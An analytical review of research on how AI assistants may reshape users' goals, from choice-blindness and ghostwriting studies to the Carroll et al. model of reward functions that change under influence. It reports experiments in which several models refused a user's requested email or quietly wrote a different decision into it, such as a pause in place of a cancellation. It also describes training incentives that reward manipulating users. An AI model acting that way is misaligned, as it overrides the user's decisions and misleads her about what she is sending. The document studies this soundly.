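If people work out their reasons after choosing, they might be able to give reasons for something they did not choose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested this by showing people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asking which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a later paper on the effect, reports that people failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time and that 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

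The researchers called this failure to notice a swapped choice "choice blindness". They found it again in a supermarket, where shoppers sampled two jams or two teas and then tried their favourite a second time. *Magic on the Menu* describes how the jam pots had an opening at each end, and the experimenter secretly turned them over so that shoppers tasted the jam they had rejected. Hall and colleagues reported in 2010 that shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In later surveys on moral and political questions, the researchers secretly reversed some of people's answers, and people accepted more than half of the reversals as their own views.

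In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, including Johansson and Hall, tested whether such a mistake could change what people thought a week later. At Lund University in Sweden, 140 people used a tablet to mark, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with 12 political statements. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of the four across the midpoint, so someone who supported free homework help for all pupils might see her answer marked as opposing it. Participants could correct any answer by pressing a button. Half only had to confirm their answers, and the rest also had to explain them.

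Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers and accepted the rest. When they answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later, they switched from their original side on 73% of the issues where they had accepted an altered answer. A week later, they were still on the opposite side on 41% of those issues. On issues where the tablet had not changed their answers, they switched sides about 12% of the time.

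The 41% may overstate the effect, because people had been less confident in the answers they failed to correct. The tablet chose at random which answers to alter, so it is fairer to compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, whether or not people corrected them. By that measure, the alterations moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes and by about 5 points after a week.

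Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who had explained it moved almost 10 points further in the first few minutes than those who had only confirmed it. This suggests that giving reasons for a position helps people adopt it. But the comparison leaves out everyone who corrected an answer, and the two groups did not clearly differ across all the altered answers. Strandberg and colleagues report that a second experiment, with 232 people, fully replicated their findings.

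Other studies found less lasting effects. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, studied preferences for faces after a swap. Strandberg and colleagues report that people's preferences shifted in the short term, but the shift had gone a week later. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces out of ten and then showed them three ratings that were wrong by three points. Participants missed about 41% of these errors, but once they knew some ratings were false, they gave the false rating as their original one only 3% of the time.

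People may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps when explaining their choices. The researchers then told them about the swaps and asked them to point out the pairs involved, which raised the total to 92%. Of the ten participants who had never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened more when the wrong picture appeared, even if they didn't report it.

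Some participants may have worked out the swaps only in hindsight, eight swaps are easier to spot than three, and a wider pupil does not prove that someone consciously noticed the change. Even so, the older experiments probably counted some people as blind to the swaps when they had noticed them but were being polite or assumed a technical fault. Politeness and assumed faults explain the political results less well, because someone who had privately noticed that the tablet was wrong would have little reason to repeat its answer on paper a week later.

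An agent with memory could create a similar situation without anyone intending it. Suppose Joan mentions that the trustees want more school visits, and the agent records this as her own goal. Later, it asks how she would like to pursue her goal. She can correct it, but if she lets the mistake pass and explains why school visits matter, she may want them a little more afterwards.

### Remembering whose idea it was

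People also put their names to things that they don't feel are theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to post four postcards online about an imaginary trip to New York. Participants wrote one themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. They could edit one of these, chose another from a set of three, and had to accept the last unchanged. They felt that the AI-written postcards belonged more to the AI than to them, but when they filled in a blank field for the author, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI on any given postcard. For half of the participants, the researchers had trained GPT-3 on the person's own writing, but this made no detectable difference to how much they felt the texts were theirs.

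Much of this reluctance seems to have come from the blank field. In a second study, 71 of 96 people named the AI when they chose the author from a list that included it. The researchers also told participants that a person called Sasha had written one of their two postcards, although GPT-3 had written both. Participants credited Sasha, or another human writer, slightly more often than they credited the AI, and felt slightly more ownership of the text they believed the AI had written.

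The name on a text therefore doesn't reliably show what its supposed author contributed or feels. Signing a text may also help a person come to regard it as their own. If Joan signs a plan that the chatbot drafted, the trustees will treat it as hers and ask her to defend it, which gives her further chances to make it her own.

The people with the postcards knew about the AI's part when they posted them. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested what people remember later. In the study, 184 people thought of short ideas for problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. A week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had come up with each idea, and written each sentence, alone or with AI.

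People who had come up with the idea and written the sentence without AI correctly identified the source of the idea 92% of the time, and those who had used AI for both did so 79% of the time. Accuracy fell to 64% among people who had come up with the idea themselves but used AI to write the sentence. When the idea came from AI and people wrote the sentence alone, they usually claimed the idea as theirs and were right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

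People also gave the AI credit for many of their own ideas that it had helped them write up, so this wasn't simply a tendency to take credit. Both mistakes make sense if people judge where an idea came from partly by who put it into words. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Their average confidence was 80 out of 100 for ideas from AI that they had written up alone, compared with 85 when they had done everything themselves.

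Each person dealt with 40 ideas about impersonal problems in a single session, so they probably confused the sources more than Joan would with three goals for her own year. Earlier research has also found that people unknowingly claim ideas from others in a group, so the problem may not be specific to AI. But the combination that produced the most mistakes is an ordinary way to use a chatbot, as when Joan takes its suggestion of evening openings and writes the proposal herself.

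### An experiment with AI-written goals

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about goals. The researchers recruited 470 adults in the United States who had not yet made any New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had been rewarding or frustrating. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to write three goals of 30 to 50 words each. The others received three first-person goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and had to retype them word for word so that both groups did a similar amount of typing.

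The participants and the model both had instructions to write goals that were specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, a common checklist known as SMART. When another AI model scored the goals on this checklist from 1 to 5, the AI-written goals averaged 4.69 and the self-written ones 3.70. Human raters who judged 90 of the goals found a similar gap.

Participants' own ratings mostly went the other way:

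| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Self-written goals | AI-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in achieving the goal | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 |
| Ownership two weeks later | 5.84 | 4.23 |
| Commitment two weeks later | 5.67 | 4.35 |

The difference in clarity was small enough to be due to chance. Chi and colleagues had expected people to be at least as confident of success with the AI-written goals, because those goals were better structured. Instead, people were less confident, even though they thought the goals were easier.

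Two weeks later, 332 participants returned. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken at least one concrete action towards two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. On average, the first group had acted on 1.95 of their three goals and the second on 1.43. People also remembered their own goals better, although the AI-written ones contained more numbers and deadlines, which could have made them easier to remember.

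Having an AI write their goals reduced people's sense of ownership most among those with little general confidence in their abilities, who lost an estimated 55% more ownership than people with high confidence. Chi and colleagues suggest that less confident people are also the most likely to ask an AI for help with their goals.

They conclude that people were less motivated because they felt less ownership. In their statistical analysis, ownership accounted for most or all of the difference in commitment, importance and confidence, and about a third of the difference in action. But the experiment randomly assigned who wrote the goals, not how much ownership people felt. Someone who thought a goal didn't suit her would probably have given it low ratings for ownership, commitment and importance, and then done less about it.

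The AI-written goals may well have suited people less. The SMART checklist doesn't measure whether a goal fits a particular person, and the model had only a short reflection to work from. The researchers measured importance by asking people whether the goal "reflects what I truly want", so some low ratings may have been accurate. People who wrote their own goals could also choose something they had been meaning to do for months, which would make them more likely to start within two weeks.

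Many people with AI-written goals reported doing at least some of what the goals described. But the study relied on these reports and had no comparison group without goals, so the 46.6% doesn't measure how often an AI-written goal leads someone to act. Some people may have taken the same steps anyway.

### Whether adoption depends on the assistant going unnoticed

Chi and colleagues asked participants how much they felt they had authored their goals. People with AI-written goals gave an average rating of 36 out of 100, compared with 95 in the other group, and their sense of ownership hardly changed over the next two weeks. These results make it harder to argue that an assistant can give people goals simply by writing them down. Perhaps an assistant has little influence over people's goals as long as its role is obvious.

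Participants in the memory experiment, by contrast, often claimed the AI's ideas as their own after writing them up themselves. Together, the two studies suggest that people adopt an assistant's goal more readily if they never noticed, or no longer remember, that the assistant proposed it. If so, an assistant's fading from attention may matter more for goals than for opinions, since people's opinions shifted during writing even when they had been warned that the assistant was biased.

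This remains a hypothesis, because Chi and colleagues did not vary visibility by itself. The people with AI-written goals knew where the goals came from, but they also had not done the work of choosing and wording them. Either could have weakened their commitment, as could goals that suited them poorly. If commitment depends on doing the work, Joan could know that the chatbot proposed the evening openings and still make the goal her own by planning them, as people do with good advice from friends.

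The second postcard study came closer to isolating the effect of visibility, because it used the same texts and changed only what people believed about who had written them. But it compared an AI with a human ghostwriter, and in both cases participants knew that the words weren't theirs. Testing the hypothesis requires people who have done the same work on the same kind of goals and differ only in whether they know about the assistant's part.

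Researchers could run such a test by relying on people to forget who suggested which goal. Participants would discuss the coming year with a chatbot, which would suggest some goals while they thought of others. A week later, they would choose three goals from memory and write them up without the chatbot. The researchers would then randomly divide them into two groups. One group would see a truthful note beside each goal, such as "The chatbot suggested this last Tuesday" or "You suggested this last Tuesday", while the other group would see only the date of the conversation. Because participants would see the notes after they had finished writing, the notes couldn't affect how well the goals suited them or how much work they had put into them.

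Before showing the notes, the researchers would ask only some participants where they thought each goal had come from, because the question might itself prompt people to remember. All participants would then rate how much each goal felt like their own and how committed they were to it. After two weeks and again after six months, they would report what they had done. Where possible, the researchers would check these reports against evidence such as bookings or receipts.

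If visibility matters, the notes should make people less committed to the goals the chatbot suggested and less likely to act on them, especially if they had taken those goals to be their own. The notes should have little effect on goals people came up with themselves. Another group could have the first conversation with a human coach, to show whether it matters that the suggestion came from an AI or only that it came from someone else.

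The study would have to be fairly large. If knowing the source explains half of the 26-point gap in action that Chi and colleagues found, researchers would need about 230 people in each group to complete the study to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Each person would need at least two goals from the chatbot.

If the notes made no difference, labelling an assistant's suggestions would do little to stop people adopting them, and how much of the choosing and writing the assistant left to the user might matter more. If the notes did weaken people's commitment, they would weaken it to good and bad goals alike, and a company that wanted its users to follow through would have a reason to leave the notes out.

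## How assistants redirect goals over long use

The people who received AI-written New Year's goals got them in a single session and knew where the goals came from. An agent with memory works with its user for months and can redirect her goals without proposing one. It stores what she has said she wants and infers what kind of person she is. It uses that inference to interpret her next request, then writes something for her to send.

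Suppose Joan's agent has helped her defend the evening openings since January. Its notes record that she is committed to them and that she tends to lose heart before big decisions. In September, she decides too few visitors are coming and asks the agent to write to the volunteers that the evenings are over. The agent could write that letter, ask her whether she's sure, or write instead that the evenings will "pause until the spring". If she sends that last version without noticing the change, the volunteers will keep their evenings free, and resuming in the spring will take less effort than cancelling a second time.

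By then, Joan's own behaviour will have helped to shape her assistant. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, point out that a user may be responding to a very different chatbot at interaction 500 than at interaction 10. Their framework is theoretical, but it is a reason for caution in applying findings from experiments on new users to people who have had an assistant for a year.

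### Models that resist a change of mind

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies what assistants do when a user's new instruction conflicts with what she wanted before. Lock-in means holding a person to her earlier preferences by preventing or ignoring a legitimate change of mind. Yang uses the term when an assistant lets what it has learned about a user over time override her current instruction without her permission. This is roughly the opposite of sycophancy, in which an assistant gives too much weight to what the user says now.

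Yang collected 118 public reports from English- and Chinese-language sites. In one, a user asked a general-purpose assistant for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused to continue. Another assistant brought up a remark about poor sleep when it refused an unrelated technical request. But a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant never to supply complete code, and was delighted when it later refused to do so. So an assistant can have good reason to follow an old instruction over a new one if the user asked for that in advance. The reports don't show how common any of this is, since people post about what annoys or amuses them.

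Yang tested the pattern under controlled conditions by having six models advise a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex. After a long conversation, the executive reversed course. In some runs, the executive defended the removal and then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others, the executive came to regret the removal and then asked for an announcement that the company would look for a replacement.

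Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the requested text in only 4 of its 45 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and GLM-5 in 34. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro each did so in 44, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Yang gave five of the models the same requests without any earlier conversation, and they fulfilled all 130. Their resistance therefore came from the earlier conversation, not from a general objection to such letters. Claude seldom refused outright and usually withheld the email while asking the executive to explain or reconsider.

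Of the 197 texts the models supplied, 71 contained changes the executive had not asked for. Most of the changes added an apology or softened the tone without altering the decision. The models departed further from the request in a second scenario, in which a founder talked through plans to take a company public, concluded that it should stay private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 runs produced that email. In 45 the model withheld it, and in 36 it wrote an email announcing a pause or a delay instead.

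A careful human assistant might also hesitate if an executive suddenly reversed a decision about someone's job. Yang's executive gave no reason for the reversal, and the models might have been more willing to go along with one that was explained. The founder's decision was only moments old, so a model could reasonably have asked whether it was final. Writing a different decision into the email is much harder to defend, because the founder would have to read it closely to notice that it was about to misinform the board.

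### Sending a letter with a different decision in it

Yang then tested how 360 adults in the United States respond to such a letter. Each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup, chose the best reasons for supporting it, and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. Later in the story, the lead investor pulled out $6,000. All participants then chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling their investment.

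Yang had written the assistant's responses in advance and randomly assigned each participant to one of six. In one group, the assistant wrote the cancellation letter. In another, it supplied a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the change. In the other four, it supplied no letter at first, but questioned or opposed the decision, or asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view.

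| Assistant's response | Sent a letter | Sent a cancellation letter | Said afterwards that they wanted a suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without saying so | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the person's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Questioned the decision without citing earlier reasons | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
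| Openly opposed the decision | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Asked whether to give its view | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |

When the assistant openly resisted, many people sent nothing, but everyone who did send a letter sent the one they had asked for. When it silently altered the letter, people were about as likely to send something as when it did what they asked, but 45 of the 60 (75%) sent the suspension letter.

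Users saw the full letter and couldn't edit it, but they could hold it back or request changes. Those who pointed out that it should announce a withdrawal got a corrected version, while those who only asked for different wording got a reworded suspension letter. Few people seem to have felt that anything was wrong. On a seven-point scale, they rated how far the assistant had questioned their decision at 2.57, almost the same as the 2.52 from people whose assistant had complied. Average ratings in the four groups without an immediate letter ranged from 4.02 to 5.00.

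Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel, which is what they had originally asked for. These are the experiment's clearest cases of an assistant redirecting what someone did.

The other 34 said they wanted a suspension. Some may have noticed the change and preferred it. Others may have sent the letter without noticing and then taken the suspension for their own decision, as some people did in the choice-blindness experiments after a tablet had altered their political answers. Yang asked about their intentions only after they had sent the letter, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

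When the assistant altered the cancellation letter, 42 of 60 people said afterwards that they wanted a suspension, compared with 26 of 60 when it wrote the letter as asked. This suggests that the altered letter changed the minds of about 16 people. Many of the 42 might have changed their minds anyway, since at least 19 of the 26 had just sent a cancellation. Their commitment to cancelling was probably weak, because the story had led everyone to champion the startup before withdrawing from it.

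Openly questioning the decision may have changed almost as many minds as silently resisting it. The two approaches differed mainly in what people sent, and someone who has sent nothing can still act on her decision the next day. Citing a person's own earlier reason had no clear effect beyond that of simply questioning the decision. The investment was imaginary, and a person with real money at stake might read the letter more carefully.

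Yang's experiments used the history of a single conversation, so they don't show how an agent would use notes from many conversations. The notes could make the problem worse, because the user may have forgotten what she said in January. They could also help if the agent updates them when she changes her mind.

### Leaving personal decisions to an assistant

Yang's participants had already decided what to do before asking for the letter. Sharma and colleagues looked at real conversations in which people left more of the decisions to Claude. The researchers called a value judgement or an action distorted if it was inconsistent with the person's own values.

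Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They had a language model rate how far each user delegated moral judgements or value-laden actions to the assistant. A user who regularly asked whether she was a good person would be rated moderate, and one who trusted only the assistant's ethical guidance would be rated severe. For actions, a severe rating meant that the user left many decisions to the assistant across different parts of their life.

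A high rating doesn't mean that anything went wrong. Sharma and colleagues compare it to the position of a patient, who depends on her doctor's judgement but may be well served by it.

In a week of conversations from December 2025, severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions each appeared in more than one in ten thousand but fewer than one in a thousand. Even these low rates could affect a large number of people. Most moderate and severe cases involved personal matters. Such cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

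In some of the severe cases, Claude wrote dozens of romantic messages for a user to send, with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. Users had nearly always asked for these messages and judgments, and they seldom argued with them. They were well aware of the assistant, so the assistant fading from their attention doesn't explain why they relied on it so heavily.

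The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found evidence of distorted actions, such as a user sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. They found no such evidence for value judgements, but a person who has adopted an assistant's values has little reason to regret it.

Regret also helps to explain why users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Someone who rates a message before sending it can't take the consequences into account. Users gave a thumbs-up much less often than usual to conversations with signs that the user's actions or value judgements had been distorted. The ratings covered whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more cautious replies. In a separate test on 360 invented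 prompts, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged replies with potential for distortion.

Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued for months. A growing share of the rated conversations concerned personal matters, but this doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. The sample may also have included fewer complaints about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them.

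Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately and couldn't follow anyone from one month to the next, so the trend doesn't show that individual users hand over more decisions the longer they use an assistant.

### What changes over a month

A few experiments have followed the same people for several weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied how people respond to an AI that tries to befriend them. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to create versions that varied in warmth, then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

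At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the colder, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But people using the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. By the end of the month, they were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. In a second trial of 1,506 people who each had only one conversation, the warmer versions had no such effect a month later.

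The extra contact had no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health. A developer who relied on ratings from first conversations would overestimate how much people would keep enjoying a warm assistant and miss its effect on what they wanted next.

About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign of dependency. Some would have fallen into this group by chance because ratings fluctuate. The comparison between versions is more informative, and it implies that for every 23 people who used a warmer version, one additional person showed this pattern. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access.

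In one study from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whether they would choose to talk to an AI, a human or both about personal issues. The share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

The change depended on what people talked about, which the researchers assigned at random. The share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those who could talk about anything. It hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics. This is good evidence that the conversations changed people's preferences, although many participants dropped out and those who stayed may have been more receptive.

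Some participants may have learned that ChatGPT was a better listener than they had expected. They also reported what they would do rather than what they did. Even so, a change in whom people prefer to confide in could later affect their goals. If Joan talks to a chatbot instead of her sister about whether to leave her job, she will hear different considerations, and the chatbot may not know how much she missed the museum the last time she left.

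Memory added little in these short trials. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. Participants noticed, and saw the AI as slightly more like a friend, but memory didn't change most other results. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied memory in more detail by having 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot had either a memory of their earlier conversations, a profile of them from a survey, or no information about them.

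People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and more willing to take its advice as the days went by, and memory didn't speed this up. On the first day, people in the two personalised groups were less willing to take its advice than those whose chatbot knew nothing about them. Memory may have had a small effect on trust, since people whose chatbot had it accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions in a later task, though no more of the impossible ones.

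These results count against the idea that memory alone quickly makes an assistant more influential. But the chatbots remembered only a few conversations, or a month of short ones, and could only talk. Joan's agent has a year of notes about her and can act on them without her involvement. In Yang's experiments, the harm came from what the assistant put in the letter, and that can happen even if the user doesn't feel close to the assistant.

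### Assistants that share the user's opinions

An assistant that learns its user's opinions can also agree with them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) tested whether people prefer this. In the study, 1,000 people in the UK spent three to five minutes discussing a subject such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich with OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers randomly chose which side the model would take and whether it would behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

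People found the assistant more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion, and they were more satisfied with it. Matching their personality had much less effect, and introverts gave the introverted assistant lower ratings than extroverts did.

People found the agreeing assistant more persuasive, but their opinions moved more after talking to one that disagreed. This difference is probably overstated, because strong answers tend to soften on their own and the experiment had no control group that answered twice without talking to an assistant. Still, the result is another reason to doubt people's own accounts of what has influenced them.

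If users choose assistants that agree with them, they may hear fewer arguments that could change their minds. An agreeable assistant might therefore influence Joan mostly by reinforcing the goals she already has. If she had doubts about the evening openings in May, an assistant that praised the plan could help her dismiss them. She might also trust it more on subjects she knows less about, where its suggestions could lead her to new goals. Eder and colleagues studied one short conversation, so they couldn't test either possibility.

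### The missing long-run evidence

Researchers don't know whether small changes in a person's values add up over repeated use. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 people to write advice about other people's dilemmas and to complete a questionnaire about their own values. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told to help them think without recommending anything. Others read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations.

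The people who talked with a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The difference was about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, but it had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without a chatbot. A person who consults an assistant every day might experience the same brief shift each time, with no lasting effect. Or she might make enough decisions during those shifts to change her life, and come to hold values that fit it.

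Longer studies have not yet measured changes in users' goals. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) relates people's reasons for using AI to problematic use a year later. In the computer simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), assistants that stuck more closely to people's past preferences left the population worse off, though the simulated people may not change their minds the way real people do.

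None of these studies randomly assigned people to use an agent with memory and followed their goals for a year. Such a study would need a comparison group because, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out, people's higher-level goals can change over months for reasons unrelated to the agent. Researchers could recruit several hundred people who had never used such an agent and randomly split them into three groups. One would get an agent with memory, another would get the same agent without memory, and the third would wait a year before getting either.

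Every three months, an interviewer would ask all participants what they were trying to achieve and what they had given up. The interviewer would have no connection with the agent, to keep the answers out of its notes. With participants' permission, the researchers would also keep the agent's notes and the messages it wrote. Whenever a participant dropped a goal, the researchers could check whether the agent stopped pursuing it and whether the participant later took it up again.

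The interviews would matter most in cases like Joan's. Suppose she cancels the evening openings in September, but the agent announces a pause, and in April she resumes them because the volunteers are expecting it. She might sincerely explain that she had only meant to take a break. Without a record of what she wanted in September, nobody could tell that the agent had changed her plan.

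## How training on preferences can reward changing them

Joan's agent could change her plans by accident, but training could also favour assistants that change what people want, even if no developer intends it. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant whenever its users are satisfied. The assistant can get more reward by giving people more of what they want, or by leading them to want what it already offers.

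Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when the second approach yields more reward. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores each step. In their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the system's actions can also change the reward function.

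### A reward function that can change

A DR-MDP has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states the world can be in. One state might be a particular set of emails in Joan's inbox.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state, θ, covers anything that affects how she judges the system's actions, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences.
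- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, if they start in s and θ and the system takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person gives this step when she judges it in cognitive state θ.

A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. The same step can earn different rewards in different cognitive states, so telling a system to maximise reward isn't a complete instruction until someone decides which cognitive state's rewards to count.

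To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare the system with one that always does nothing, a policy they call π_noop (short for "no operation"). They write ξ^θ for the sequence of cognitive states a person passes through. A policy influences her if it changes the probabilities of these sequences:

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every policy that scores best on it changes how the person's preferences would otherwise have developed. The definition also covers side effects, so a system can have an influence incentive without planning to change anyone.

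### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing. His scores depend on the state he is in:

| Bob's cognitive state | Score for exposure | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
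| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Suppose training adds up the scores Bob gives each step as it happens. He scores the first exposure −100, because he is still in his natural state when he judges it, and each later exposure 100. Over H steps, constant exposure totals 100(H − 1) − 100, while doing nothing totals 10H. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps, 20 to 0, but exposure scores higher over three, 100 to 30, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step.

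Influencing Bob therefore earns more reward than not influencing him once the horizon exceeds two steps. Bob's natural self doesn't want to be shown conspiracy theories even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but by then the natural self's score no longer counts.

Perhaps −100 is too small a penalty for turning someone into a conspiracy theorist, but a large enough penalty would have to grow with the horizon. Over 100 steps, doing nothing would score higher than influencing Bob only if he scored the first exposure below −8,900. If his natural self could exaggerate his scores to protect himself, his influenced self could do the same.

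We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the system should leave Bob as he is. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge when tired and welcomes it once she has more energy. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, so their judgement about which changes are legitimate must rest on something outside the model.

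### Why neither long nor short horizons are safe

Carroll and colleagues prove that Bob's case is part of a more general pattern. Their theorem covers finite settings with two cognitive states, no chance events and no way back after the change. Let θ_0 be the person's original state and θ_Δ the changed one. Let s_0 be the state of the world at the start and s_Δ its state just after the change. Write r̄ for the average reward per step in the long run. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

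r̄(π, s_Δ, θ_Δ) − max r̄(π′, s_0, θ_0) > ε

where ε is a positive number and the maximum covers every policy π′ that never causes the change. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that earns the most reward will change the person.

If a system can keep people more satisfied on average after changing them than it ever could without changing them, it earns more total reward by changing them, given a long enough horizon. Making the change takes a limited number of steps and loses a limited amount of reward, and the gain from the higher average accumulates over later steps until it exceeds that loss. The theorem doesn't cover Bob because he can change back, but the same reasoning applies to him, since his long-run average is 100 with constant exposure and 10 without it.

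The theorem doesn't show that real people can become more satisfied in this way, or that training would discover how to do it. It also assumes that scores from different cognitive states are on the same scale. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. After the influence, she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers doing nothing in both states, yet the system gets more reward by influencing her at every step but the last, because influence raises both scores. An assistant could likewise raise its reward by making Joan a more generous rater, without doing anything better.

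A developer might try to avoid these problems by training an assistant to consider only its next step. In the paper's clickbait example, a site can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more at first, but it disillusions her with the site's recommendations, which then earn less. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses the clickbait because the drop in earnings comes later. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could lead a system to discover slower strategies, such as addicting its users.

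It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. A recommender may choose one video at a time but base each choice on how long it predicts the user will keep watching in that session. If its developer repeatedly retrains it on the results, it can come to make the same choices as a system that plans the whole session.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgement counts, one of which is to add up the scores a person gives at the time. In the table, r_t(θ) is the reward for step t as judged in cognitive state θ, Σ sums over the steps, and P_noop is a probability given that the system does nothing.

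| Objective | What the system maximises | Closest current method | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t) | Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to increase clicks | Rewards moving people into states that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Σ r_t(θ_H) | RLHF | Ignores every objection the person had before the end |
| Initial reward | Σ r_t(θ_0) | Learning a user's preferences once, then training on long conversations | Causes lock-in, and can still change the person |
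| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P_noop(θ_t = θ) r_t(θ) | Research proposals for recommenders | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still change them for the worse |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t), if cognitive states develop as they would under π_noop | None | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | r_t(θ_t), one step at a time | Most recommenders in use, and RLHF if each reply is one step | Ignores delayed harm, as with clickbait |
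| Privileged reward | Σ r_t(θ_chosen) | Methods that try to correct for people's biases | Someone has to choose the right cognitive state, and the system can still move people away from it |
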